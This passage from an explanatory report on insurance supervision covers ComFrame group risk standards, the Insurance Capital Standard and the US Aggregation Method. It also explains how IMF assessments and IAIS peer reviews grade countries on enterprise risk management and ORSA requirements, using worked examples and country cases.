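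Subsidiaries' investments can also add up to a large exposure that none of them knows about. One might hold a bank's bonds, a second keep its cash there and a third have derivative contracts with it. The Head must therefore have a group-wide investment policy with criteria for the quality of investments (CF 16.6.a) and limits on concentration (CF 16.6.b). It must also set criteria for investments in the group's own companies (CF 16.6.c) and watch for breaches across the group (CF 16.6.d). ComFrame also requires processes for communicating the group's risk appetite internally and externally (CF 16.4.a), though outsiders may get less detail.

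CF 16.7 covers the group's insurance business. The group must have procedures to ensure that it bases underwriting, pricing and reserves on reliable data (CF 16.7.a). Under its claims policy, it must use what it learns from claims in its underwriting and reinsurance (CF 16.7.b). If repair costs jump in one country, for example, underwriters elsewhere can check whether their prices are too low. The group's reinsurance strategy must address, among other things, how much reinsurance a subsidiary may buy on its own and how far the group depends on any one reinsurer (CF 16.7.c).

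The group must have an actuarial policy that sets common practices for the data, assumptions and models behind its technical provisions, the amounts it sets aside for future claims (CF 16.7.d). Each year the group's actuaries must report to the board on whether those provisions are reliable and sufficient, and on the group's future financial condition (CF 16.7.e). Directors therefore have two forward-looking assessments, the actuaries' report and the ORSA, and the IAIS recommends checking that both use consistent assumptions.

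For liquidity, the Head must test the group against severe but plausible demands for cash (CF 16.9.a) and hold enough liquid, unpledged assets (CF 16.9.b). Suppose a group would have to pay out 90 in a crisis and would receive only 60, so it must raise the other 30 by selling assets. If it expects to sell them at 10% below their normal value, it should hold assets normally worth at least 33.3. The Head must also have a plan for raising money under stress (CF 16.9.c) and include the stress test results in its annual report to the group's supervisor (CF 16.9.d).

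Every IAIG must have a recovery plan, review it regularly and act if the group comes under severe stress (CF 16.15.a). The guidance recommends setting triggers in advance, such as a likely breach of the capital requirement, so that managers don't lose weeks debating whether the group is in crisis. The plan should set out how long each option would take and what it would cost, whether that is raising capital, stopping dividends and bonuses, or selling a subsidiary. The group's information systems must be able to supply the necessary figures in time (CF 16.15.b).

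### When capital cannot move

A group-wide ORSA must consider whether capital and other assets can move between the group's companies. Suppose a group owns two insurers in different countries. Company A has capital of 250 and a requirement of 160, while Company B has capital of 150 and a requirement of 120. If their risks are unrelated, the square-root rule described earlier gives the whole group a requirement of 200. The group's capital of 400 is a comfortable 200% of that requirement.

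Company B now loses 90. For simplicity, the requirements stay the same.

| Invented group | Company A | Company B | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 160 | 120 | 200 |
| Capital before the loss | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Capital after the loss | 250 | 60 | 310 |
| If A sends B 60 | 190 | 120 | 310 |
| If A can send only 20 | 230 | 80 | 310 |

The group's ratio after the loss is 155%, whichever company holds the money. If A can send 60, both companies meet their requirements. If A can send only 20, B is still 40 short and its supervisor will have to step in, even though the group as a whole has 110 more than it needs.

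Company A's supervisor might well limit the payment, because its job is to protect A's policyholders and the group is visibly in trouble. Currency controls or the time it takes to move the money could have the same effect.

The group's capital requirement is 80 lower than the sum of A's and B's. This saving depends on spare capital being able to reach whichever company suffers the loss. If no capital can move, the group needs the full 280, split correctly between the two. The IAIS therefore recommends that a group be able to show how much of its diversification benefit would remain in a crisis. The group should also work out which subsidiaries might need new capital and whether the rest of the group would have enough transferable capital to supply it.

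A group can prepare for this by keeping more capital in B from the start, which costs money, or by having A reinsure B, so that A must pay B under a contract when the loss occurs. Legally enforceable arrangements like this are more dependable than expecting the parent to help. The same problem arises with cash, so the IAIG must keep its liquid assets "in appropriate locations".

### A common number for every group

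Each group builds its own economic capital model, so a supervisor cannot directly compare results across groups. The Insurance Capital Standard (ICS), which IAIS members adopted on 5 December 2024, is meant to solve this. It is the quantitative part of ComFrame and sets a capital requirement for the whole group. If an IAIG's capital falls below 100% of that requirement, the supervisor begins to intervene. The IAIS's *Introductory note ICS related ComFrame standards* (2025) describes the aim as a common language for supervisors to discuss a group's solvency.

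An IAIG still needs an ORSA alongside the ICS. The ICS excludes liquidity risk, for instance, which the IAIG must examine through its own stress tests. A group can also have a healthy overall ratio while a subsidiary is short of capital, as the two-company example shows. The ICS gives the supervisor a capital requirement to compare with the group's own figure. If the group's model produces a much lower figure, the supervisor can ask why.

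Each country still has to put the ICS into its own rules, and how much has to change depends on its existing rules. The European Union's capital regime, Solvency II, was already largely in line with the ICS, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *IAIS approves new global standard for capital requirements*. The United States had developed an alternative to the ICS.

### The American method

US regulators had argued that the ICS would hurt American sellers of life insurance and annuities, as ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Makes Peace With International Insurance Capital Standards Group* (2024) reported. They proposed the Aggregation Method instead. The ICS treats the group as a single business with one consolidated balance sheet. The Aggregation Method takes each company's capital and capital requirement under its local rules, makes some adjustments and totals each across the group.

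Without adjustments, the method would compare the invented group's 310 of capital after the loss with 280, the sum of the two local requirements, giving a ratio of 111% instead of 155%. The American approach looks stricter in this example because it gives no credit for diversification between the two companies. But the result also depends on how strict the local rules are, which varies from country to country.

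The main adjustment deals with these differences. Suppose the average insurer abroad has capital of 300 and a requirement of 100, while the average American ratio is 200%. The method keeps the foreign insurer's surplus of 200 but restates its capital as 400 and its requirement as 200, so its ratio becomes 200%, the same as the American average. A working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) recommended this approach in August 2025.

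In November 2024 the IAIS concluded that the Aggregation Method provides a basis for producing outcomes comparable to the ICS. It said further work was needed on how the method treats interest rates and when it prompts supervisors to act. The NAIC's *Summary and Resolution of Comments on the Exposure Draft* (2026) includes the evidence for this, in a draft review of the US system that the working group discussed on 2 June 2026. In the IAIS's tests, the two methods gave similar warnings for American groups that sell property and other non-life insurance. They sometimes disagreed for life insurance groups, which in some scenarios fell below the ICS requirement but passed under the Aggregation Method.

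This can happen because the American ratio is built from local ones. If every insurer in a group has at least the capital its own rules require, their total capital is at least their total requirement. The ratio for the group's insurance business therefore cannot fall below 100% until at least one insurer's does. If local rules mean that a problem shows up late in an insurer's ratio, it will show up late in the group ratio too.

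The insurer that backed a thirty-year promise with a ten-year bond, for example, ended up short because interest rates had fallen. A rule that still valued the promise at the old rate would show no shortfall. The newer American rules, called principles-based reserving, do respond to interest rates, although the NAIC found that their larger safety margins dampen the effect. Those margins also make the reserves more conservative to begin with, which counts in the method's favour. But some older policies remain under the previous rules, and the working group could not find data showing how fast newer policies are replacing them.

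The draft proposed that life IAIGs report how much of their reserves fall under each set of rules, and how their group ratio would change in an interest rate scenario. It also called for clearer instructions on what regulators should discuss with a group whose ratio has dropped, and at what level. American regulators can already act before an insurer breaches its minimum capital if they think it is in a hazardous condition, and the draft argued that this counts as intervention too.

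The working group also hoped to use the ORSA as evidence, because American groups already test for changes in interest rates in it. The drafters found it hard to make more than a general connection, since each ORSA reflects an insurer's own view of its risks. An ORSA may therefore be very useful to that insurer's supervisor but give other countries little to compare. The drafters proposed copying the results of one ORSA scenario into the standard group capital template.

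As of late 2026, no outside assessor has judged how well any country implements the ICS. The IAIS (2025) planned for its members to begin assessing their own progress in early 2026, and planned a similar exercise for ComFrame. It has also published the final rules on reporting and disclosing ICS results. Detailed assessments of individual countries are due to start in 2027, according to Insurance Business' *Insurance association adopts global Insurance Capital Standard*. The United States will follow the same timetable. The IAIS's chair, Shigeru Ariizumi, said in Moonstone's *Global Insurance Capital Standard gets the nod* that assessors will ask whether each country's version is at least as prudent as the ICS.

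### The industry's objections

Insurers and trade bodies argued in the IAIS's 2018 consultations that ComFrame would put IAIGs at a competitive disadvantage. The argument has some force near the thresholds. A group with assets of $49 billion and premiums of $9 billion may compete for the same customers as a slightly larger one, but only the larger group has to pay for the extra models, tests and reports. The supervisor can bring in a group that rearranges its business to avoid ComFrame, but the guidance gives no example of bringing in a group that simply stays small enough. Still, most of the additional requirements concern risks that grow with size and foreign business, and a well-run group would probably want to meet many of these requirements anyway. The disadvantage would be more serious if only some countries applied ComFrame.

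Critics also called ComFrame a needless extra layer. The ICPs already apply to groups, and their guidance recommends much of what ComFrame requires, including a group-wide ORSA that allows for trapped capital. But the IAIS wants ComFrame to close gaps between supervisors and provide a basis for comparing how countries oversee IAIGs. Recommendations could hardly do that, because countries aren't graded on whether they follow them.

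The IAIS responded to the complaint that ComFrame was too prescriptive by citing proportionality, as it usually does. ComFrame also favours neither centralised nor decentralised group structures. Some of its standards are still long lists. The standard on reinsurance strategy lists eight issues to consider where they apply, and the annual liquidity report must cover at least six items. Proportionality allows a supervisor to accept a short liquidity report, but the report must still cover all six.

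In a newer dispute, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, told the NAIC working group in May 2026 that it opposed public reporting of Aggregation Method results. It argued that the figures would confuse investors, partly because they may not be comparable with those of similar groups abroad. The association has an interest in less disclosure, but if it is right about comparability, supervisors who use the ratios to compare groups will have the same difficulty.

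## How do the IMF and World Bank judge whether a country observes the principle?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess insurance supervision as an optional part of the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), their examination of a country's whole financial system. A small team compares the country's laws and its supervisor's work with each Insurance Core Principle and grades how well the country observes it. For Principle 16, France, the United Kingdom and Indonesia received the second-highest grade, and New Zealand the third. These grades are hard to compare because the assessors worked in different years, used different versions of the principles and made many judgement calls.

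### Who gets graded

The IMF runs the Financial Sector Assessment Program alone in rich countries and with the World Bank in developing ones. Under rules the IMF adopted in 2021, jurisdictions with the most important financial sectors must undergo a stability assessment every five or ten years, while participation is voluntary for others. The IMF publishes a detailed assessment only if the country agrees.

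Grades are a voluntary part of a stability assessment, even for a country that must take part in the FSAP. *Use of Supervisory Standards in the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Das, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2017) sets out what the IMF has agreed on this with the IAIS and the standard setters for banking and securities. Governments are still under some pressure to accept grades. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies committed to FSAPs in 2009 and 2010, and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the main financial authorities, publishes the date of each member's latest graded assessment.

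If a country wants grades, the assessors cover all the principles and write a detailed assessment. Otherwise the IMF can do a focused review of selected principles, without grades. The findings of that review go into a technical note or into the main report on the country's financial stability. IMF staff and the country's authorities jointly choose between a detailed assessment and a focused review. They consider how important and vulnerable the insurance sector is, and how much the sector, its supervision and the ICPs have changed since the last graded assessment.

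As a middle option, IMF staff proposed in 2014 to concentrate on the principles that matter most for financial stability. The IAIS and other standard setters objected that the principles depend on one another. For example, a supervisor can hardly be good at reviewing ORSAs if it lacks staff or the power to demand changes, which other principles cover. The standard setters also pointed out that supervisors use full assessments to judge how well their counterparts abroad do the job. The IMF therefore kept full grading and agreed with the standard setters on a list of base principles from which to start a focused review.

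The agreement sets no timetable for graded assessments because they are voluntary, so a country can go years without one. The IMF assessed French insurance supervision in 2013, did only a focused review in 2019 and gave full grades again in 2024. Switzerland is home to five IAIGs, but the IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) is a technical note, not a graded assessment. A country can also accept grades for one part of its financial system and not another. In 2016, New Zealand had full grades for banking and insurance but a limited, ungraded review of securities regulation, according to *IMF 2016 review of New Zealand*, a briefing from the FMA, one of the country's regulators.

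### What the grades mean

Assessors can give a principle one of five grades.

| Grade | When assessors give it |
|---|---|
| Observed | The country observes every standard that applies to it |
| Largely Observed | The shortcomings are minor, and assessors do not doubt that the authorities can fix them |
| Partly Observed | The country has made progress, but the shortcomings are serious enough to raise that doubt |
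| Not Observed | The country has made no real progress |
| Not Applicable | The requirement has no bearing on the country |

A country needs satisfactory supervisory practice as well as law, so a country with an excellent ORSA law would still fail the standard on supervisory review if its supervisor never read an ORSA. Assessors may describe a reform that is about to take effect, but they grade only what exists at the time of the assessment.

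A country must observe all sixteen standards in Principle 16 to get the top grade. If it observes fifteen, it gets Largely Observed at best. If a country had a 95% chance of meeting each standard, and these chances were independent (in practice they are not), it would have a 44% chance of meeting all sixteen. A country that oversees IAIGs must also meet the ComFrame standards if the assessment includes them. The IMF counted 25 of these under Principle 16 in the 2019 text, which would lower the chance to 12%.

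For grades below the top one, assessors give less weight to the number of gaps than to whether they trust the authorities to close them. A country with eight minor gaps may be rated Largely Observed, while one with four serious gaps is rated Partly Observed. The definitions do not say what counts as "minor", so assessors have to decide.

Assessors also have to decide what a standard requires in a particular country. Principle 15, on investment, calls for quantitative requirements on complex assets "where appropriate". France and the United Kingdom have no such requirements and instead require insurers to invest prudently in assets they understand. The IMF's assessors accepted this approach in both countries and graded the principle Observed.

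Assessors do not use the IAIS's guidance in grading a country, but they can use the country's own guidance, so a country does not need to put every requirement into an act of parliament. France's supervisor, for example, has agreed to apply all the guidelines of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), and the IMF relied heavily on these in describing how France meets Principle 16.

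### France

The IMF assessed France in December 2024 against the 2019 text of the principles, including ComFrame, and published the results in August 2025. France has one of the world's five largest insurance sectors, with 660 insurers, and was home to eight IAIGs at the time of the assessment. The country's financial supervisor, the ACPR, oversees them all.

The French authorities first assessed themselves and supported their assessment with examples of their supervisory work. The assessors then met staff of the ACPR and the finance ministry, as well as insurers and professional bodies. For each principle, they described the rules and practice, then gave a grade, comments and often recommendations. Like an insurer writing its ORSA, the authorities had an incentive to describe their own work favourably, and the examples and meetings let the assessors check their account.

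The IMF's *France Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance* (2025) rates France Observed on fifteen principles, Largely Observed on eight and Partly Observed on one. France was weakest at handling failing insurers, because the ACPR lacked some of the tools it would need to wind up or rescue one.

The assessors graded France Largely Observed on Principle 16. They thought well of the basic ORSA system. The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to do an ORSA regularly, and again without delay if their risks change significantly. The ACPR uses a tool to check whether the reports address all the requirements, and reviews them together for emerging risks. EIOPA's guidelines let a group apply to do a single ORSA for all its companies, but France does not allow this, so the ACPR receives an ORSA from every insurer as well as from every group.

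The gaps were mostly in the rules for IAIGs, where the IMF listed seven ComFrame standards that French rules did not fully cover. France did not explicitly require an independent review of a group's ERM framework every three years, as ComFrame does, although internal auditors might cover parts of it. Groups also did not have to apply lessons from claims to their reinsurance policy, state in their reinsurance strategy how much reinsurance a subsidiary could buy on its own, or run stress tests on exposures added up across the whole group.

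Recovery plans were a separate problem because French law requires them only from insurers and groups with more than €50 billion in assets. A group with fewer assets can still be an IAIG if its premiums are large enough, so some IAIGs did not have to write a recovery plan.

Several of these gaps are in the written rules rather than in what French groups do. The IMF saw evidence that IAIGs already connect their reinsurance plans with their capital plans, though no rule explicitly required it. It also found that supervisors already collected the liquidity information that ComFrame requires in an annual report. A written rule would still be useful, because a group can stop doing what it does by choice, and the supervisor would then have less basis for objecting. But a reader who saw only the list of seven standards would probably think French supervision weaker than the assessors did. They wrote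 that further guidance could easily fix the shortcomings.

The IMF recommended that the ACPR review its rules against ComFrame, require liquidity risk management plans from insurers and IAIGs, and extend recovery planning to every IAIG. It also recommended that the ACPR regularly review whether other significant insurers need a recovery plan. European reforms were about to introduce liquidity plans, but too late for the assessment to take them into account.

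### The same rules in the United Kingdom

The IMF's *United Kingdom Detailed Assessment of Observance of Insurance Core Principles* (2022) allows an unusually close comparison because the UK's insurance rules were still identical to the EU's when the IMF assessed them in 2021, after the UK had left the EU. The assessors also used the same 2019 text and, by agreement with the authorities, included ComFrame. They graded seventeen principles Observed, six Largely Observed and one Partly Observed. The weakest was again the handling of failing insurers.

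The United Kingdom was also rated Largely Observed on Principle 16, for similar reasons. The assessors questioned seven ComFrame standards, six of which were also questioned in France. Some of the wording is almost the same in both assessments, which suggests that the team in France built on the earlier UK assessment. British rules often covered two-thirds or more of a ComFrame standard's requirements, and the assessors did not consider the missing parts significant.

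The two teams differed on standard 16.5, which requires every insurer to explain in its asset-liability policy how that policy links to product design, pricing and investment. European rules do not explicitly require this. The team assessing the UK counted this as a gap, the only one it found outside ComFrame, and recommended new rules or guidance. The team assessing France noticed the same omission but did not list it as a gap. It pointed to an EIOPA guideline under which an insurer's underwriting policy has to take account of investment constraints in product design and pricing.

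Both readings are reasonable. Under the French reading, it is enough that insurers must make the connection somewhere, while under the British one they must make it in the document the standard names. The choice of reading did not affect the grades, because both countries also had ComFrame gaps. But for a country with no IAIGs and no other shortcomings, it would determine whether the grade was Observed or Largely Observed.

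Besides the change on 16.5, the IMF recommended that the UK review its rules against ComFrame, require liquidity plans from IAIGs and finish their recovery plans. It also wanted guidance requiring groups to consider in their group-wide ORSA whether capital can move between their companies. French groups already had to do this under EIOPA's ORSA guidelines.

The assessors also learned that British supervisors had come to put less emphasis on ORSA reports from the largest insurers, because they talk to these firms about risk throughout the year and so learn little from the reports. They found the reports more useful for smaller insurers, which they meet less often. The IMF called this interesting and did not criticise it. It seems a sensible use of time if the conversations cover the same material as the reports, though it means supervisors may rely least on the longest and most expensive ORSAs.

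### Two older cases

Assessors visited New Zealand and Indonesia in 2016 and used the 2011 principles as revised in 2015, when there were still 26 principles and no ComFrame standards. The assessments are too old to be a guide to either country today, but they still show how assessors treat a country that has only recently begun to build its system.

Ho and Tower (2017), in *New Zealand Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance*, graded Principle 16 Partly Observed in New Zealand, where the central bank had supervised insurers only since 2010. Insurers had to have a written programme for managing their main risks, but they did not have to carry out an ORSA. The rules did not require a rigorous process for identifying and measuring risks across the whole business, or a way to update the ERM framework as new information came in. There were also gaps on asset-liability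 management and on how pricing and product development relate to investment.

New Zealand did have something similar to an ORSA, an annual financial condition report in which an insurer's appointed actuary described the material risks to its solvency and quantified them where practicable. Ho and Tower thought this less extensive than an ORSA but objective and particularly useful. They recommended that the central bank issue full ERM guidelines and consider requiring an ORSA, perhaps by expanding the actuary's report. Who writes the report would also matter, because today's standards make the board and senior management responsible for the ORSA.

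These gaps reflected a disagreement about how closely to supervise insurers. The central bank relied on directors to run their firms well and on public disclosure to keep them honest, and it deliberately avoided in-depth inspections. In their reply to the assessment, the authorities argued that inspections are intrusive and costly, and can weaken directors' incentive to find and manage risks. Ho and Tower wanted the central bank to monitor insurers enough to know that self-discipline was working, but did not ask it to give up its approach.

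The assessors had the better case, because a supervisor that rarely checks cannot tell careful directors from careless ones. The authorities' argument could apply to any system of self-assessment, since directors who expect the supervisor to catch every problem may well check less carefully themselves.

When a joint IMF and World Bank mission assessed Indonesia, the country's financial regulator, the OJK, had issued more than 100 new regulations in three years and had just introduced the ORSA. In *Indonesia Financial Sector Assessment Program*, Sugimoto and Randle (2018) graded Principle 16 Largely Observed, although implementation in practice was "yet to be seen". Some domestic and foreign-owned insurers seemed to have the framework in place, and the assessors had no material concerns about the rest. They recommended that the OJK explain the aims of the new rules to the industry, compare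 how insurers were applying them and say clearly what it expected of stress tests and risk tolerance statements.

This grade was generous, because the OJK had had little time to develop any supervisory practice. It had 44 staff to supervise about 140 insurers and reinsurers and 200 brokers, and the assessors told it to review whether it had enough experts, particularly actuaries. They also saw no evidence that it checked insurers' more sophisticated calculations of capital requirements. An ORSA contains similarly sophisticated calculations, so the same weakness could have affected the quality of the OJK's ORSA reviews.

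The Indonesian authorities agreed with many of the assessment's comments but felt that others did not fully allow for proportionality in an insurance sector that was still developing.

Indonesia, whose ORSA requirement had no track record, thus got a higher grade than New Zealand, which had a working actuarial report but no ORSA requirement. The grading rules allow this because Indonesia had already adopted most of what the principle requires and New Zealand had not. But the grades do not show that Indonesian insurers understood their risks better.

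### What a visit reveals

The IAIS also reviews its members, mainly by questionnaire. Its latest review of Principle 16 had 55 graded questions, which 67 authorities answered, according to the IAIS's *Aggregate Report of Peer Review of Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes* (2024). The review covered far more countries than the FSAP could reach in a year, but an FSAP team can ask for proof and follow up on an odd answer.

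In the British assessment, the assessors learned from supervisors' descriptions of their work that the supervisors take less interest in the ORSAs of the largest firms. A checklist would not have revealed this, because a supervisor that reviews ORSAs can truthfully tick the box saying so. The assessors also read supervisory files and saw that supervisors had paid particular attention to liquidity after the market turmoil of March 2020.

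The IMF also found that British supervisors' in-depth reviews of insurers sometimes consisted only of reading documents and talking to senior managers, without speaking to the staff who do the daily work. It recommended more on-site inspections. This weakness matters for Principle 16 because an insurer's risk limits work only if the people who write policies and buy investments follow them, and senior managers may not know whether they do.

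Assessment visits also have limits. Two assessors covered all 26 principles in Indonesia in about two weeks, and two outside experts did the same in New Zealand in about three. The British assessment took place entirely in virtual meetings because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In all four countries, the authorities wrote the self-assessment and supplied examples of their own work to support it. In Indonesia, these examples did not identify the insurers. A supervisor that wanted to look good could choose its best cases. Assessors can ask for other cases and hear from the industry, but they do not have time to check many files.

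### Why the grades are hard to compare

| Country | When assessors did their work | Version of the ICPs | Grade for Principle 16 | All principles: Observed / Largely / Partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2024 | 2019, with ComFrame | Largely Observed | 15 / 8 / 1 |
| United Kingdom | June to November 2021 | 2019, with ComFrame | Largely Observed | 17 / 6 / 1 |
| Indonesia | September to October 2016 | 2011, revised 2015 | Largely Observed | 6 / 13 / 7 |
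| New Zealand | August to September 2016 | 2011, revised 2015 | Partly Observed | 3 / 10 / 13 |

Three of the four grades given for Principle 16 are the same, but the countries' situations were very different. France had years of experience with ORSAs and mostly lacked detailed rules for its largest groups, while Indonesia had barely started. If the assessors in Indonesia had used the 2019 text, they would also have had to look for requirements missing from the older version, such as stress tests against economy-wide shocks where necessary. Using the newer text would have been very unlikely to raise Indonesia's grade and might well have lowered it.

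The numbering of the standards has also changed, so matching findings from different assessments by number can mean comparing different requirements. Ho and Tower found that New Zealand fell short on 16.9 and 16.10, which at the time dealt with keeping the ERM framework up to date. Those numbers now refer to the standards on liquidity and the ORSA.

The assessors also covered different parts of each market. In the UK they left out insurers too small for Solvency II, which made up a quarter of all authorised insurers but a very small share of the market. The British grade therefore does not show whether supervisors ask too much or too little of the smallest firms, where proportionality is most disputed. In New Zealand they excluded two state schemes, one for earthquakes and one for personal injury. In France they included 23 pension funds that follow different valuation and capital rules and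 make up most of the 10% of the market outside Solvency II. Those funds alone lowered the grades for two other principles, on valuation and capital, to Largely Observed.

Grades can also go out of date quickly. The IAIS adopted the current text in the same month that the IMF assessed France against the old one. The new duty to consider recovery options applies to insurers generally, but French recovery law covers only the largest firms. The next assessors might therefore find a new gap in France even if nothing there has changed, unless they accept that other insurers already consider recovery options in their ORSAs.

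## What do the insurance supervisors' own reviews show?

In the IAIS's October 2024 peer review of Principle 16, 47 of the 67 authorities received one of the top two grades, but only five received the highest. More than a quarter did not require insurers to carry out an ORSA. The IAIS has also examined 16 major insurance markets more closely, and six countries at their own request. Those closer reviews found some rules that supervisors could not show they enforced and some good practice that no rule required, both of which are easy to miss in a questionnaire.

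### The 2024 peer review

The IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) covers the sixteen basic standards but not ComFrame. The IAIS first scored the answers to the 55 graded questions against fixed criteria. Seven experts from supervisors in six countries then carried out a desk-based review of the answers and drafted a report on each authority. The authorities sent back 292 comments, and the experts accepted corrections supported by enough information.

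| Region | Authorities taking part | Share of members | Observed | Largely Observed | Partly Observed | Not Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 7 | 100% | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe | 13 | 62% | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America | 6 | 55% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Central and Eastern Europe, Transcaucasia | 13 | 48% | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia and Oceania | 11 | 46% | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
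| Middle East and North Africa | 5 | 45% | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Offshore centres and the Caribbean | 6 | 32% | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6 | 25% | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All regions | 67 | 42% | 5 | 42 | 19 | 1 |

All 20 authorities in North America and Western Europe were rated at least Largely Observed, compared with two of the eleven in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa. Nine of the thirteen Western European authorities are in EU countries, which share the Solvency II rules, so much of that region's good result reflects a single set of rules. Results were also better in richer jurisdictions. Among authorities from Financial Stability Board or OECD members, which are mostly rich, 15% were rated Partly Observed, while 44% of those elsewhere were rated Partly or Not Observed.

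### The standards that decide the grade

Authorities did best on standard 16.8, which requires insurers to plan for their cash needs, and standard 16.7, which requires them to have an underwriting policy. At least 90% of authorities received one of the two best grades on each. They did worst on standard 16.15, which concerns recovery from a crisis. Only 57% received one of the two best grades, and 30% were graded Not Observed, the highest share for any standard.

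Only 14 of the 67 authorities (21%) were rated Observed on standard 16.15. The top overall grade requires an Observed rating on every applicable standard, so no more than 21% could get it. The actual share was 7%, because nine of those 14 fell short on at least one of the other fifteen standards. Standard 16.9, on detailed liquidity management, had the next-lowest share of Observed ratings, at 28%.

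These two standards contain requirements that the IAIS added in 2019, so countries had had only about four years to adopt them. Both also applied only "as necessary" at the time. An authority that decided case by case which insurers to include would have had to choose a lower answer on the IAIS questionnaire, even if it picked the right insurers. The IAIS had already concluded from an earlier review that both standards needed clarifying, and it was rewriting them when it published these results. Some of the low grades are probably due to this lack of clarity.

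Most authorities said they do not regularly assess an insurer's asset-liability management policy when they evaluate its ERM framework. This policy should stop an insurer from backing a thirty-year promise with a ten-year bond. Authorities generally leave it to on-site inspections or review it when they already have concerns. Waiting for concerns is a poor way to find mismatches because they can stay hidden for years.

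Of the authorities that answered the optional questions, 63% fully and explicitly required insurers to consider risks from the rest of their group. The figure was 42% for cyber risk and 37% for climate risk, and about a quarter did not address either risk at all.

### Countries without an ORSA

Standard 16.10 requires supervisors to make insurers carry out a regular ORSA, and the other ORSA standards depend on it. For this standard, 64% of authorities were rated Observed and 28% (19 authorities) were rated Not Observed. The experts judged substance over form, so they would presumably have counted an equivalent exercise with a different name, but they still found many authorities that had neither required insurers to do an ORSA nor told them they were expected to.

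Very few authorities fell between the two extremes, probably because of the questionnaire's design. The IAIS asked three questions on this standard: how the country requires an ORSA, whether insurers must document it, and how often the authority checks that they do it. An authority that answered "no requirement or expectation" to the first question skipped the other two, so it could not earn partial credit. An authority with an ORSA law probably also has documentation rules and some kind of check.

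Some of the 19 authorities that did not require an ORSA did better on standards 16.12, 16.13 and 16.14, which specify what an ORSA should contain. The IAIS names only four standards on which more than 20% of authorities were Not Observed, and these three are not among them, so at least six of the 19 must have received a better grade than Not Observed on each. This is possible because a country can require some of the same work without requiring an ORSA. For example, one of the questions on 16.13 is whether insurers must assess the quality of their capital.

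The published totals also do not show how much the lack of an ORSA requirement lowered an authority's overall grade. Twenty authorities were graded Partly Observed or Not Observed on the principle as a whole, and they may be almost the same ones that failed 16.10. If they are not, some authorities were graded Largely Observed, which is meant for minor shortcomings, without having adopted the principle's central requirement.

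The IAIS encouraged these members to introduce an ORSA requirement. In July 2026 it published a note on the aims of an ORSA and the steps for implementing one, intended for countries moving to risk-based capital rules.

### What outsiders cannot learn

The IAIS shows results by country only to its members, and authorities could opt out of sharing theirs even with them. A few grades are still easy to work out because the published report lists who took part. For example, all seven North American authorities were graded Largely Observed, so New York's must have been too.

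But nobody outside the IAIS can tell which 19 authorities had no ORSA requirement. New Zealand had none when the IMF graded it in 2016. It took part in the peer review, but the totals do not show whether it had introduced one by then. Policyholders and foreign investors therefore cannot use the review to judge a particular country. The secrecy also removes most of the public pressure that a bad grade might create, although other supervisors can still apply some pressure.

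The totals also weight each authority equally, so Lesotho counts as much as Germany. They do not measure the share of the world's insurance sold by companies that must carry out an ORSA. That share may well be higher than 64%, since large markets did better than small ones.

Supervisors also described their work in answers that did not count towards the grade. One in Asia or Oceania had imposed extra capital requirements on insurers with serious weaknesses in risk management. One in Western Europe had barred an insurer from paying dividends because the insurer had not adequately explained its capital and liquidity position. The IAIS does not name these supervisors either, so outsiders cannot check what happened next.

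### A better result on reinsurance

The IAIS has since reviewed Principle 13, which covers how insurers use reinsurance and other ways of passing on risk. Its *Peer review of reinsurance and other forms of risk transfer* (2026) rated 27 of 80 authorities Observed and 41 Largely Observed. This means 34% received the top grade, compared with 7% for Principle 16, and 85% received one of the top two grades, compared with 70%.

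The number of standards would produce much of the gap in top grades even if supervisors were no better at overseeing reinsurance, though they may in fact be better at it. Principle 13 has six standards, but 58 of the 80 authorities had to meet only five because the one on passing risk to capital markets did not apply to them. An authority with an independent 80% chance of meeting each standard would have a 33% chance of meeting all five and a 3% chance of meeting all sixteen in Principle 16.

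Under the all-standards rule, a standard that is Not Applicable does not count against a country. This is why 27 authorities were Observed overall, although only 20 were Observed on the standard on capital markets. Standard 16.15 could not be rated Not Applicable as easily, because insurers can get into trouble in any country.

Countries had also had longer to adopt Principle 13, which the IAIS last revised in 2017. The authorities that answered were different too. In North America, none was rated Observed on Principle 16 and five of seven were on Principle 13, but the first group included four American states and the second included six different ones.

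### How far to trust a questionnaire

In the peer review, authorities answered questions about themselves, and experts graded the answers using the same criteria. This is a strength of the review, because two officials with identical rules might disagree on whether their shortcomings were minor. The experts had much less protection against wrong or flattering answers, because they did not visit the authorities.

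In one of the questions that counted towards the grade, the IAIS asked authorities whether, and how quickly, they had resolved their concerns about insurers' risk management. Authorities that had had no concerns could answer "not applicable", whether because their insurers were all well run or because they had never looked closely.

Limited participation is another weakness. Only 42% of IAIS members answered this questionnaire, although the by-laws commit them to periodic self-assessments and peer reviews. Japan, mainland China and India did not answer. The 100% participation rate for North America is misleading because the IAIS counted the United States as a single participant, although only four of its 56 state-level members answered.

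Low participation in Africa and the Caribbean does not distort the global total much. Weighting each region by its membership, estimated from participation rates, lowers the share of authorities rated at least Largely Observed from 70% to about 67%. A bigger concern is that the authorities that volunteered may not be typical of their region. The six from Sub-Saharan Africa, out of about 24, may be the best prepared, or they may be the ones that most wanted free advice. At the extremes, the global figure would be 30% if every absent member had been rated Partly or Not Observed, and 87% if every one had been rated at least Largely Observed.

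The 70% figure therefore fairly describes the authorities that answered, but it is a weak estimate for the rest of the world. The finding about ORSAs is more reliable, because an authority has little reason to falsely deny that it requires one. At least 19 of the IAIS's members probably had no such requirement.

### Checking the answers

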